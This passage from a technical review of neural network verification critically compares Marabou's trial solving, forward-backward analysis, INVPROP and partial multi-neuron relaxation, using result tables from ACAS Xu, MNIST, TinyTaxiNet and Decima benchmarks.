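Fixing more neurons made little difference to the number of queries Marabou solved. It solved the same 106 of the 120 queries with every limit up to 8 seconds, and one more with a limit of 16 seconds. The solving time kept falling as the limit rose, but beyond 8 seconds per trial the procedure no longer saved time overall.

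Wu and colleagues repeated this experiment for the final version of the paper. The trials fixed fewer ReLUs, between 14.1% and 18.7% depending on the limit, and there was again no overall gain beyond 8 seconds. Neither version reports how many neurons each pass fixed, how many passes the procedure needed or how the percentages varied between networks, so readers cannot tell on which networks the trials fixed few ReLUs, or whether those were the networks where the procedure wasted time.

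### Solved queries with and without the trials

The main experiment in the final version covered 680 queries. Of these, 180 checked four safety properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Another 200 tested the robustness of two TinyTaxiNet networks, with 128 and 176 ReLUs, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The other 300 tested three MNIST digit classifiers with 100, 200 and 400 ReLUs. Each query ran on eight cores with a one-hour wall-clock limit that included the trials.

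Wu and colleagues ran the comparison twice, with and without a direction heuristic that also uses polarity. This heuristic chooses which phase of a neuron to explore first and how to repair an assignment that violates a ReLU. The averages below count every unsolved query as taking the full 3,600 seconds.

| Networks | Direction heuristic | Solved, no trials | Solved, trials | Average time, no trials | Average time, trials |
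|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Off | 175 | 175 | 399 s | 429 s |
| ACAS Xu | On | 176 | 176 | 396 s | 419 s |
| TinyTaxiNet | Off | 181 | 183 | 460 s | 412 s |
| TinyTaxiNet | On | 181 | 184 | 456 s | 404 s |
| MNIST | Off | 203 | 204 | 1,372 s | 1,411 s |
| MNIST | On | 209 | 214 | 1,328 s | 1,324 s |
| All | Off | 559 | 562 | 846 s | 857 s |
| All | On | 566 | 574 | 825 s | 814 s |

Over all 680 queries, the trials made the average time about 1% longer without the direction heuristic and about 1% shorter with it. The number of solved queries rose by three and eight, respectively, but these are small differences for a single run.

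The procedure worked best on TinyTaxiNet, where it cut the average time by about a tenth and solved two or three more queries. On ACAS Xu, it added 23 to 30 seconds per query without solving any more queries. The results on MNIST depended on the direction heuristic.

The trials helped more consistently on UNSAT queries, where the number solved rose from 458 to 463 without the direction heuristic and from 461 to 465 with it. On SAT queries, the number solved fell from 101 to 99 without the heuristic and rose from 105 to 109 with it. The time to find a counterexample depends heavily on search order, so changes this small may not mean much.

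The result also depends on the time limit. With the direction heuristic on, Marabou had solved more queries without the trials than with them at every point up to about 500 seconds, and fewer after that. With a five-minute limit, the trials would have appeared to make Marabou worse.

### Results for individual networks

The early version of the paper gives separate results for each image network. It used an older configuration of Marabou and a different second taxiway network, with 512 inputs instead of 128. The table shows how many UNSAT queries Marabou solved when it split on ReLUs.

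| Networks | ReLUs | Heuristic off, no trials | Heuristic off, trials | Heuristic on, no trials | Heuristic on, trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 91 | 88 | 95 | 94 |
| MNIST1 | 100 | 69 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| MNIST2 | 200 | 44 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| MNIST3 | 400 | 48 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| TaxiNet1 | 128 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| TaxiNet2 | 176 | 51 | 58 | 53 | 58 |

TaxiNet2 shows the procedure at its best. Without the direction heuristic, the trials raised the number of solved UNSAT queries from 51 to 58 and cut the total time for solved queries from 4,895 seconds to 539. That is about nine seconds per query, trials included. A pass over 176 undecided ReLUs would take 44 seconds if every trial ran to its limit, so either most trials ended early or most phases were already fixed. (The text credits the trials with speed-ups of more than eightfold on many TaxiNet1 queries, but in the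 published totals the large saving is on TaxiNet2.)

On the MNIST networks, trial solving added 17 solved UNSAT queries when the direction heuristic was off and none when it was on. Either technique alone seems to have been enough for most of those queries. Wu and colleagues describe the two techniques as complementary, which fits the taxiway networks better than the MNIST networks.

The slowdown from the trials is clearest on easy queries. Every configuration found three counterexamples each for ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4. With the direction heuristic off, the trials raised the total time to find them from 35 seconds to 417 for property 3, and from 33 seconds to 318 for property 4. Marabou could find each counterexample in about 11 seconds, but first spent around a minute and a half or two minutes on trials.

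Without the direction heuristic, the trials helped Marabou solve 22 more queries overall in the early experiment but only three more in the final one. Marabou had improved in the meantime. With the same splitting method and no trials, it solved 487 queries in the early experiment and 554 in the final one, which left fewer for the trials to add. The benchmarks, hardware and time budgets had also changed, so the solver's improvement may not fully explain the difference.

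### What this leaves open for Marabou 2.0

In the final 2020 experiments, Marabou used symbolic bounds only for networks with at most ten inputs, which included ACAS Xu but none of the image networks. The trials therefore solved additional queries only where Marabou ran without symbolic bounds. Symbolic bounds or DeepPoly might have fixed some of the same neurons in far less time. The experiment cannot test this, because ACAS Xu also differs from the image networks in its properties, number of inputs and method of splitting.

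Marabou 2.0 runs DeepPoly by default, so fewer neurons may be left for the trials to fix. Its faster preprocessing and case splits could let each trial get further in two seconds, but they also shorten the search, so there is less time to save by fixing a neuron.

The number of cores could also change the result. The default configuration described in the *Marabou* README uses a single thread. The two-second trials in the 32-core experiment used up to 992 seconds of processor time per query, so on one core they could take more than 16 minutes of a one-hour limit. The search would also slow down, but probably by less, because it doesn't divide as evenly between cores. For example, if the trials take 100 seconds on eight cores and save 150 seconds of search, they save time overall. If the trials take eight times as long on one core and the search takes only four times as long, the trials then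 take 800 seconds and save 600.

No later work appears to have repeated the measurement on Marabou 2.0. The runtime comparison Wu and colleagues published with that release did not use the external LP solver that the procedure now needs. Marabou's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists convex optimization, abstract interpretation and Split-and-Conquer, but does not mention iterative propagation. A new test would need to start from DeepPoly bounds and report both how many additional neurons the trials fix and how much processor and wall-clock time they take.

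## Backward passes from the property in forward-backward analysis

Like trial solving, forward-backward analysis uses the output condition to fix neurons that forward bounds cannot fix. It does this by solving linear programs instead of running a short search for each neuron. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, for networks so deep that forward bounds alone prove very little.

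Interval propagation, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly all start from the input set, so their bounds cover the values a neuron takes over every allowed input. Many of those inputs lead to safe outputs, but a solver looking for a counterexample only needs bounds that hold for inputs with unsafe outputs. Those bounds can be much narrower. If they leave some neuron with no possible value, there is no counterexample and the query is UNSAT.

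### Fixing a ReLU from the output

Take the two-neuron network from the trial-solving example, with x in [−1, 3] and

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1).

Forward bounds put y between 0 and 7. Suppose the query is whether y can reach 5. The second ReLU outputs at most 4, so in every counterexample the first must output at least 1 and is therefore active.

The same reasoning can answer a query without any search. Suppose the network has a second output, w = 2 − ReLU(x), and the unsafe set requires both y ≥ 5 and w ≥ 1.5. The forward range of w is [−1, 2], so forward bounds alone rule out neither condition. But w ≥ 1.5 requires ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5, while y ≥ 5 requires ReLU(x) ≥ 1. No value satisfies both, so the query is UNSAT.

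With only one output and the earlier threshold of 1.5, where the trial succeeded, working backward doesn't tighten any bounds. The first ReLU would have to output at least 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, which it always does because a ReLU's output is never negative.

### How the passes alternate

The analysis keeps two descriptions of each neuron's possible values, which Wu and colleagues call abstract elements. The forward element comes from the inputs and the backward element from the output condition. In their experiments, both are DeepPoly bounds.

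1. The forward pass runs DeepPoly from the inputs. If the resulting outputs don't overlap the unsafe set, the query is UNSAT.
2. The backward pass starts from the unsafe set and works toward the inputs. For each neuron, it solves one linear program for the smallest possible value and one for the largest.
3. It narrows the neuron's backward element to this range. If nothing remains, the query is UNSAT.
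4. The next forward pass computes each layer from both elements of the layer before and keeps only the values that both results allow.
5. The passes repeat until a round fixes no new phase, usually within six rounds. A complete solver then takes over, starting from the tightened bounds.

The linear programs for a layer contain that layer, a relaxation of the layers after it, their current bounds and the output condition. They leave out the earlier layers, so the programs near the output are small. The programs for different neurons in the same layer can also run in parallel.

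Leaving out the earlier layers loses some precision, because a linear program can then combine neuron values that no single input produces. In the example, y ≥ 5 requires x ≥ 2. The backward pass finds only that the first ReLU outputs at least 1, since it allows the second ReLU to output 4 at the same time.

The loss can be much larger. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same two ReLUs, x in [−2, 2] and an output between 1 and 1.02. The constraints before the ReLUs give x in [−2, 2], and those after them give only x ≤ 1.02, so the two ranges overlap in [−2, 1.02]. All the constraints together give x in [0, 0.01], which is more than 100 times narrower than that overlap.

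Their method, INVPROP, therefore relaxes the whole network at once. In this example, the triangle relaxation with the output condition gives x in [−1.2, 0.01]. Those bounds shrink the triangles, and solving again raises the lower bound to about −0.014. Instead of using an LP solver, INVPROP improves its bounds by gradient ascent on the dual problem, which lets it run on a graphics processor. Any valid choice of dual variables gives a sound bound.

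### Queries proved without search

Wu and colleagues tested forward-backward analysis on Decima, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which must finish before others can start. Decima uses a graph neural network (GNN), which passes information along the graph and then scores every stage that is ready to run. Unrolling these steps gives an ordinary network of 140 layers, counting linear and activation layers separately. The median number of activations is 5,845 with five jobs and 10,997 with ten. The activations are Leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, so each still has two linear phases.

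The property was strategy-proofness, meaning that a user whose job would not run next should not be able to make it run next by exaggerating its number of tasks and their total duration. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the queries hard by looking for states where the two leading jobs had similar scores and letting the owner of the second-ranked job exaggerate.

They also trained two MNIST classifiers with Leaky ReLUs, one with five hidden layers and one with eight, each 100 neurons wide. The queries tested whether the classification of 100 test images could change when each pixel moved by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

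The table gives results with no complete search afterward. "One round" means a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass. The times are averages over the queries each version proved.

| Queries | Total | Proved, forward only | Proved, one round | Proved, repeated rounds | Seconds, forward only | Seconds, one round | Seconds, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decima, 5 jobs | 66 | 0 | 22 | 25 | – | 11.8 | 17.6 |
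| Decima, 10 jobs | 232 | 0 | 83 | 94 | – | 38.5 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 100 | 31 | 52 | 56 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 100 | 24 | 43 | 46 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first backward pass. On MNIST, it added 40 proved queries, and further rounds added seven. On Decima, it added 105, and further rounds added 14.

The Decima result, which looks like the stronger one because DeepPoly alone proved nothing, comes from an experiment that Wu and colleagues set up to make this comparison informative. They chose to let the user exaggerate the job's figures by a factor of up to 8. Forward bounds could prove most of the properties when the factor was below 1.5, and neither kind of analysis usually succeeded without search when it was above 8. The backward pass therefore matters most for properties of intermediate difficulty, like those in this experiment.

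There is little evidence on how network depth affects the gain from backward passes. On MNIST, forward bounds proved 31 queries with five hidden layers and 24 with eight, while repeated rounds proved 56 and 46. The gain was about the same, at 25 and 22 queries. Decima is far deeper, but its architecture, inputs and properties also differ, so comparing it with MNIST cannot isolate the effect of depth.

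Wu and colleagues don't report how much the bounds narrowed or how many neurons remained unstable. Their only measure of tightness is the number of queries proved, which misses any improvement that didn't lead to a proof. Shmuel and Katz later ran complete search on the two MNIST benchmarks and used a modified form of these passes in their root procedure, but they didn't test the backward pass separately.

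### The effect on complete search

In the main Decima experiment, the user could exaggerate by a factor of up to 20. When the passes failed to resolve a query, Gurobi searched an exact MILP encoding that started from the tightened bounds. The baseline ran the same search with forward DeepPoly bounds, which Wu and colleagues describe as equivalent to the best complete configuration of ERAN. Each query had 32 threads and a one-hour limit. The last column counts each unsolved query as taking the full hour.

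| Jobs | Queries | Version | Solved | Average seconds, solved queries | Average seconds, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | Forward only | 26 | 1,259 | 2,678 |
| 5 | 66 | One round | 46 | 677 | 1,563 |
| 5 | 66 | Repeated rounds | 49 | 777 | 1,504 |
| 10 | 232 | Forward only | 207 | 221 | 585 |
| 10 | 232 | One round | 224 | 206 | 323 |
| 10 | 232 | Repeated rounds | 226 | 324 | 409 |

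One round solved 37 more queries than forward bounds and reduced the average time over all queries by more than 40% in both groups. The MILP encoding already let Gurobi use the output condition in every version, but applying the condition earlier, to the bounds themselves, still made a large difference. Abstract analysis alone rarely succeeds at such large factors, so much of this gain probably came from speeding up the search rather than from making it unnecessary.

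Repeating the passes was less clearly worthwhile. It solved five more queries than a single round, but raised the average time across all ten-job queries from 323 to 409 seconds. When Wu and colleagues ran both versions for two hours on the 23 queries that neither had solved, a single round solved one and repeated rounds solved four. They recommend repeating the passes when computing resources are not a concern.

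Forward bounds alone were faster on some easy queries. In the plot of queries solved against time allowed, backward passes clearly helped only beyond about 100 seconds, and repeated rounds overtook a single round only beyond 1,000 seconds.

The gain was also much larger with five jobs than with ten, although the five-job networks have about half as many activations. One round increased solved queries by 77% with five jobs and by 8% with ten. This is partly because the larger networks were easier to verify on this benchmark, which left less room to improve. Forward bounds had already solved 89% of the ten-job queries but only 39% of the five-job ones.

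### The cost of the linear programs

The paper does not report the time spent on linear programs separately from search time. A backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron, or about 22,000 for a typical ten-job network if each activation is counted once. Wu and colleagues refined the inputs and outputs of activations as separate layers, so the actual number could be about twice that.

The tests without search best show how long the analysis takes. With repeated rounds, the ten-job proofs took an average of 51 seconds. This average includes the DeepPoly passes but covers only queries where the analysis found a proof and could stop. Undecided queries had to continue until a round fixed no more phases, and may have taken longer.

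These are also wall-clock times on 32 threads. If all the threads were busy throughout, 51 seconds would be 27 minutes of processor time. One round on MNIST would use at most about 75 seconds of processor time per proved query, even on the deeper network. That could be practical once at the root, but not at thousands of nodes.

The Decima experiments used a separate tool, vegas, with Gurobi for the search. Marabou searches differently and runs on one thread by default, so neither the added time nor the saving in those experiments applies directly to Marabou.

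### Satisfiable queries

If a query has a counterexample, its values satisfy every constraint in the linear programs of a sound analysis. Each neuron therefore keeps at least one possible value, and the backward pass never reaches a contradiction. The test without search could only leave such a query undecided.

Backward passes may still help a complete solver find the counterexample. The query y ≥ 5 in the first example is satisfiable, since x = 3 gives y = 7, and the backward pass correctly fixes the first ReLU as active. The solver then has one fewer neuron to split. This works only if every counterexample puts the neuron in the same phase. If many counterexamples are spread over different regions, the bounds have to cover all of them and may hardly narrow.

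The Decima results don't show how often this helped. Wu and colleagues found counterexamples for 20 of the 298 queries, but they don't say which versions found them or how long they took. Even if forward bounds had led to none of the 20, at least 17 of the 37 additional queries solved with one round must have been UNSAT. (The paper reports 257 properties proved, 20 disproved and 28 undecided, which makes 305. If 250 were proved, the counts would add up to 298 and match the 270 queries solved with one round.)

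### How much the output condition excludes

In the two-neuron example, the backward pass fixes a ReLU when the property requires y ≥ 5, but fixes none when the required lower bound is 4 or less. The backward pass gains little from a condition that most allowed inputs satisfy.

The clearest evidence for this is an experiment by Kotha and colleagues on which starting states lead a controlled moving object into a small obstacle region several steps later. The allowed starting states covered a wide area, so bounds computed from the input barely constrained the neurons' values, while the output condition of reaching the obstacle was narrow. For starting states ten steps back, repeatedly tightening the bounds with the output condition reduced the total width of the ranges in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude.

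Robustness queries are often the reverse, with a small input set and an unsafe set that only requires a wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested 50 images on each of four MNIST networks. The number verified rose from 149 to 154 of 200. There was no gain on the smallest network, and the number rose from 37 to 40 on the largest, which has nine layers of 200 neurons. Average times fell on three networks and rose on the other.

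That gain is much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues measured on MNIST, but their baseline was DeepPoly without search. α,β-CROWN already optimizes its bounds and splits neurons, so it leaves fewer unsolved queries that using the output condition could help resolve. The networks and allowed pixel changes also differed.

INVPROP also helped on a version of the object detector YOLO with 167,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN verified 348 of the 464 properties within four seconds each without tightening any intermediate bounds, so INVPROP could not improve these results. Of the other 116, α,β-CROWN verified 48 without INVPROP and 54 with it, under a five-minute limit. INVPROP also sped up almost all the solved queries in this group. Kotha and colleagues consider the benchmark well suited to the method because a counterexample has to satisfy several output conditions at once.

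The researchers applied INVPROP only to the last two intermediate layers. Tightening every layer makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the depth, since each layer's bounds require a calculation through the whole network. They say the computation for an ordinary forward analysis grows linearly with depth. In a deep network, tightening only the layers nearest the output keeps the computation manageable but doesn't improve the bounds of earlier layers.

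An unsafe set is harder to use when it consists of alternatives. The Decima property, for example, fails if any of the exaggerating job's ready stages gets the highest score. The constraints in a linear program must all hold at once, so the simplest approach is to analyze each stage separately, which repeats the passes and possibly the search.

Wu and colleagues reduced this repetition by checking several stages at once. Decima scores each stage by applying the same small network to a list of numbers describing it. They replaced these stages with one artificial stage whose numbers could take any value in the combined ranges. If the artificial stage cannot get the highest score, neither can any of the real ones. If the check fails, the tool removes one stage from the group, checks it separately and tries again with the rest.

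The experiment compared grouping stages with analyzing them separately, on queries with at least four ready stages. Both approaches used repeated rounds and complete search. With ten jobs, both solved all 66 queries, and grouping cut the total time from 33,061 seconds to 16,028. With five jobs, grouping solved 19 of 26 queries instead of 18, and the total time for solved queries fell from 20,600 seconds to 13,112. In two cases grouping saved no time or added some, because the group checks kept failing and the tool had to analyze most of the stages separately anyway.

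## Bounds over several neurons at the start of Marabou's search

DeepPoly, α-CROWN and forward-backward analysis all relax each activation separately. Shmuel and Katz tested a procedure, run at the start of Marabou's search, that also bounds some neurons jointly in groups of two or three. They call it partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR) because most neurons keep only their single-neuron bounds. Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries with PMNR and 202 with DeepPoly. However, PMNR also adds linear programs and changes the relaxation slopes, and on the network with the largest gain, these may have mattered more than the joint bounds.

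### What separate bounds lose

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and let

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so both are unstable. The upper lines of their triangles are

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,  y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. This bound can be as large as 3, but the true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

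Better lines can't fix this, because the triangle is already the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU on this range. Each upper line touches its ReLU only where that ReLU's input is −2 or 2. But x₁ + x₂ is −2 or 2 only when x₁ − x₂ is 0, so the two lines are never exact at the same (x₁, x₂).

The joint bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 uses this fact and holds in all four combinations of phases. If both ReLUs are active, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and neither can exceed x₁ + 1. If both are inactive, the sum is 0. The joint bound gives the exact maximum of 2. If the query asks whether y₁ + y₂ can reach 2.5, the solver can return UNSAT immediately, whereas with the triangles it would have to split on both ReLUs.

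Researchers call the limit on separate relaxations the convex relaxation barrier, after *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) by Salman, Yang and colleagues. The lost correlation between neurons is one of three sources of error that Salman and colleagues list. The others are loose bounds in early layers, which loosen those in later layers, and the error that each unstable ReLU adds.

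*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for any convex relaxation, however many neurons it treats together, and any error threshold, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's error exceeds the threshold. A complete verifier therefore still needs to split. The paper's analysis also suggests that joint bounds at the nodes would reduce the number of subproblems needed, but this doesn't apply directly to PMNR, because Marabou uses joint bounds only at the root and carries only the tightened bounds on individual neurons into the search. Shmuel and Katz list using joint bounds during the search as future work.

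### How PMNR tightens the root

1. Run DeepPoly. If the bounds already contradict each other, the query is UNSAT.
2. Score every neuron with an undecided phase, choose the layer with the highest total score, and take its two or three highest-scoring neurons.
3. Form joint bounds by adding and subtracting the outputs of these neurons, with a multiple of each neuron's input subtracted from its output.
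4. Make the constant in each joint bound as tight as possible, partly by trying every combination of the neurons' phases.
5. Solve linear programs that include the joint bounds, and use the results to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.
6. Repeat until the bounds stop changing or the procedure has completed ten rounds.

The scoring method in step 2 comes from a branching heuristic that estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound on the network's output. Shmuel and Katz reason that a neuron is worth splitting on when its separate bounds are too loose, so a joint bound may help there too. Their version, NSSE, estimates the range of the output in each of the neuron's phases and combines the estimates into one score, which is higher for wider ranges.

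The number of joint bounds grows quickly with the number of neurons chosen. Two neurons allow four patterns of plus and minus signs, three allow 20, and four allow 72. For this reason, PMNR uses at most three neurons. In the paper's worked example, PMNR uses each pattern with two multiples of the inputs, so two neurons give eight bounds.

For step 4, Shmuel and Katz generalized INVPROP, the dual method described in the last section, to other activation functions. PMNR first optimizes each constant with the usual relaxations. It then fixes the chosen neurons in each combination of phases, replaces their relaxations with exact lines and optimizes again. It must keep the loosest of these results because any combination might occur. This is the same check as the four cases above, but with the rest of the network relaxed. With two ReLUs, it takes five optimizations per joint bound, or 40 for all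 eight bounds. Three ReLUs would need 360.

PMNR can detect that some combinations of phases are impossible, but it doesn't pass this information to Marabou's search, which could use it to rule out branches.

Step 5 is a modified form of forward-backward analysis. It solves linear programs in both the forward and backward passes, and the forward-pass programs include the constraints on a neuron's own layer and earlier ones. PMNR also chooses new slopes for the single-neuron relaxations before this step.

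Shmuel and Katz prove that the final bounds are never looser than the DeepPoly bounds PMNR starts from, but the proof does not cover running time. They also tested PMNR-ALL, which builds joint bounds for nearly every undecided neuron by taking consecutive groups of two or three in each layer. The number of joint bounds grows in proportion to network size in PMNR-ALL but stays the same in PMNR.

### Results on six networks

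All six networks classify MNIST digits. The three Marabou configurations differed only at the root, where they used DeepPoly, PMNR or PMNR-ALL. All three ran DeepPoly at later nodes. Each query had a time limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours) on a two-core machine with 4 GB of memory.

The two largest benchmarks are the MNIST benchmarks Wu and colleagues used to test forward-backward analysis, each with 100 images and pixel changes of up to 0.02. The other four networks have 36 queries each, or 144 of the 344 in total, and all of these test the first image in the MNIST test set. They allow pixel changes of up to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08, presumably with one query for each of the nine wrong digits at each size.

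The names in the table refer to activation functions. Sign returns the sign of its input, Max returns the largest of several inputs, and Bilinear multiplies its inputs. Times are averages over the queries each configuration solved.

| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Queries | Solved, DeepPoly | Solved, PMNR | Solved, PMNR-ALL | Seconds, DeepPoly | Seconds, PMNR | Seconds, PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
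| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 | 129 | 67 | 5,003 |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 8 | 800 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 | 501 | 294 | – |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 14 | 392 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 | 16 | 1,321 | – |
| ReluSignMax | 6 | 511 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 6,742 | 6,138 | – |
| ReluBilinearSoftmax | 9 | 586 | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 | 46 | 54 | 6,485 |
| LeakyReluSigmoid | 10 | 280 | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 50 |
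| All | | | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 | 751 | 619 | 4,622 |

About two-thirds of PMNR's gain over DeepPoly comes from LeakyReLU 8×100, where Marabou solved 65 more queries. With DeepPoly, Marabou had solved nearly all the queries on the five-layer network but only a third of those on the eight-layer one. Depth alone doesn't explain the benefit, since Marabou solved only three more queries with PMNR on the 14-layer network. That network is much narrower, and most of its queries allow larger pixel changes.

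The time saving is clearest on LeakyReLU 5×100. Marabou solved all 100 queries in a total of about 6,700 seconds with PMNR, but took about 12,500 seconds to solve 97 with DeepPoly. The PMNR total is lower even though it includes three more queries, so the root procedure must have saved more time than it took there.

On ReluSignMax, DeepPoly and PMNR each solved 18 queries, but their average times combine very fast and very slow queries. Two other configurations, described below, solved only nine queries on this network, averaging 2 and 34 seconds. If DeepPoly and PMNR also solved those nine within seconds, their remaining nine averaged about 13,500 seconds for DeepPoly, just under the limit, and about 12,200 for PMNR. With a three-hour limit, each would probably have solved only nine queries.

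ReluBilinearSoftmax is the only network on which PMNR-ALL solved more queries than PMNR. PMNR-ALL solved all 36 queries in a total of 65 hours, while PMNR solved 29 of them in 26 minutes. If PMNR's seven unsolved queries are counted at the full time limit, its average is about 2,800 seconds per query, still less than half of PMNR-ALL's. Someone who needs an answer to every query might accept the longer time, but this benchmark covers only one image.

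PMNR-ALL did badly elsewhere, solving no queries on three networks, including LeakyReLU 14×28, where DeepPoly solved most of them quickly. PMNR-ALL probably spent the entire time limit at the root. Like PMNR, it could run up to ten rounds. Shmuel and Katz did not test a lower maximum, which might have left time for the search. PMNR-ALL is also their own stand-in for methods that build joint bounds throughout a network, and they leave a comparison with established methods, such as PRIMA, to future work. These results are therefore weak evidence against building joint bounds throughout a network.

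The small benchmarks provide less evidence than 36 independent queries would. On ReluSignMax and LeakyReluSigmoid, the number of queries each configuration solved was a multiple of nine, as would happen if Marabou solved either all or none of the queries for each size of pixel change. The nine additional queries PMNR solved on LeakyReluSigmoid may therefore amount to one more size of change on one image.

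The results also don't distinguish SAT from UNSAT. The larger pixel changes could well produce counterexamples, so some of the differences may be due to search order.

### The claimed 17% reduction in running time

Shmuel and Katz report that PMNR reduced the average running time by 17%, from 751 seconds to 619. The two averages cover different sets of queries, so comparing them has all the problems described in the first section.

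The 18 solved queries on ReluSignMax account for 80% of DeepPoly's total time and 59% of PMNR's. Without that network, the comparison reverses, with DeepPoly averaging about 164 seconds and PMNR about 268. PMNR's average then covers 99 more queries than DeepPoly's, so the reversal doesn't mean that PMNR was slower.

Counting each unsolved query as taking the full time limit gives averages of about 6,260 seconds for DeepPoly and 2,300 seconds for PMNR, a 63% reduction. This is a fairer summary of the whole benchmark, but two-thirds of the time saved again comes from LeakyReLU 8×100, so a different mix of networks could give a very different figure.

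(The text of the paper disagrees with its tables in several places. It gives 156 solved queries for DeepPoly on the first four networks, but the table gives 174, which also matches the claimed 40% improvement. The claimed 612% improvement over PMNR-ALL on these networks should be 512%, since 245 is about 6.1 times 40.)

### Easy queries and extra rounds

Shmuel and Katz found that DeepPoly was faster on several dozen easy queries, which both configurations solved quickly, on every network except LeakyReluSigmoid. PMNR solved fewer queries than DeepPoly at short time limits but more at longer ones. The paper doesn't report how much time PMNR spent at the root, so it is unclear how hard a query has to be before PMNR saves more time than it uses.

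To reduce the overhead, Marabou can run fewer rounds of PMNR. With one round, it solved 298 queries in an average of 451 seconds, compared with 301 queries in an average of 619 seconds with up to ten rounds. The extra rounds added one query on LeakyReLU 8×100, two on LeakyReLU 14×28 and none on the other networks. If unsolved queries are counted at the full time limit, the averages are almost the same, about 2,280 seconds for one round and 2,300 for up to ten.

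The extra rounds appear to have slowed some queries considerably on LeakyReLU 14×28. With one round, Marabou solved 27 queries in an average of 137 seconds. With up to ten rounds, it solved 29 in an average of 1,321 seconds, or about 38,300 seconds in total. The two additional queries can account for at most 28,200 of those seconds. If the other 27 were the same queries as before, they averaged at least 374 seconds, more than two and a half times as long as with one round.

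One round therefore looks like the better default on these benchmarks. Someone with a few difficult queries and plenty of time might still prefer ten.

### Separating the joint bounds from the linear programs

PMNR differs from DeepPoly in at least four ways. It adds joint bounds, solves linear programs, uses the output condition and chooses new slopes. The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to tell which of these differences lets PMNR solve a query.

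The example's last hidden layer has two ReLUs, r and s, and the output is 26.1 − r − 3s. The query asks whether the output can be negative. The inputs of r and s are

p + q − t  and  2 − p + q − 5t,

where p, q and t are outputs of the previous layer, with p in [0, 2], q in [0, 5] and t in [0, 1]. Both inputs can be as high as 7, and DeepPoly gives the output a lower bound of −0.15, which is just too low to prove the property.

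The input of r can reach 7 only if p is 2, and the input of s can reach 7 only if p is 0, so they cannot both reach 7 at once. A joint bound on r and s uses this fact to raise the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1, so the query is UNSAT.

But the same result could have been reached from the output condition, without any joint bound. A negative output requires r + 3s to exceed 26.1. Neither ReLU can output more than 7, so r must be above 5.1 and s above 6.3, which means both are active. Replacing them with their inputs turns the output into 20.1 + 2p − 4q + 16t, which is at least 0.1. A backward pass followed by a forward pass would find this proof.

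In an experiment reported in their appendix, Shmuel and Katz replaced PMNR with forward-backward analysis, using F+BC, Wu and colleagues' version that repeats the passes. In another experiment, they kept PMNR but chose the layer and its neurons at random instead of by score. The table shows the number of queries solved in each case.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | F+BC | PMNR, random neurons | PMNR, one round | PMNR |
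|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 27 | 29 |
| ReluSignMax | 36 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| ReluBilinearSoftmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 29 |
| LeakyReluSigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 194 | 273 | 298 | 301 |

Shmuel and Katz present the gap between F+BC and PMNR as evidence for the tighter bounds that PMNR infers. The gap is not strong evidence for the joint bounds in particular, because the two procedures also differ in other ways. F+BC, as Wu and colleagues defined it, has no linear programs in the forward pass, and its slopes differ from PMNR's.

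The F+BC configuration also seems to have been weaker than the original analysis. In 2022, the same analysis proved 46 properties of the LeakyReLU 8×100 network without any search, in an average of under four seconds on 32 threads. In Marabou, it solved 33, even with a complete search afterwards and almost four hours per query. Wu and colleagues used the first 100 images that the network classified correctly, while Shmuel and Katz describe theirs as the first 100, but this probably changes only a few queries. The slower machines are unlikely to explain the difference, since four seconds on 32 threads is about two minutes of processor time.

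The other two experiments cast more doubt on how much the joint bounds help on this network. In one round, PMNR bounds at most three of the 800 hidden neurons jointly, yet Marabou solved 97 queries, compared with 33 for DeepPoly. With up to ten rounds, choosing the neurons at random worked as well as choosing them by score. Joint bounds on so few neurons, however they were chosen, are unlikely to have nearly tripled the number of solved queries. The linear programs and new slopes affect the whole network, so they more likely produced most of the gain.

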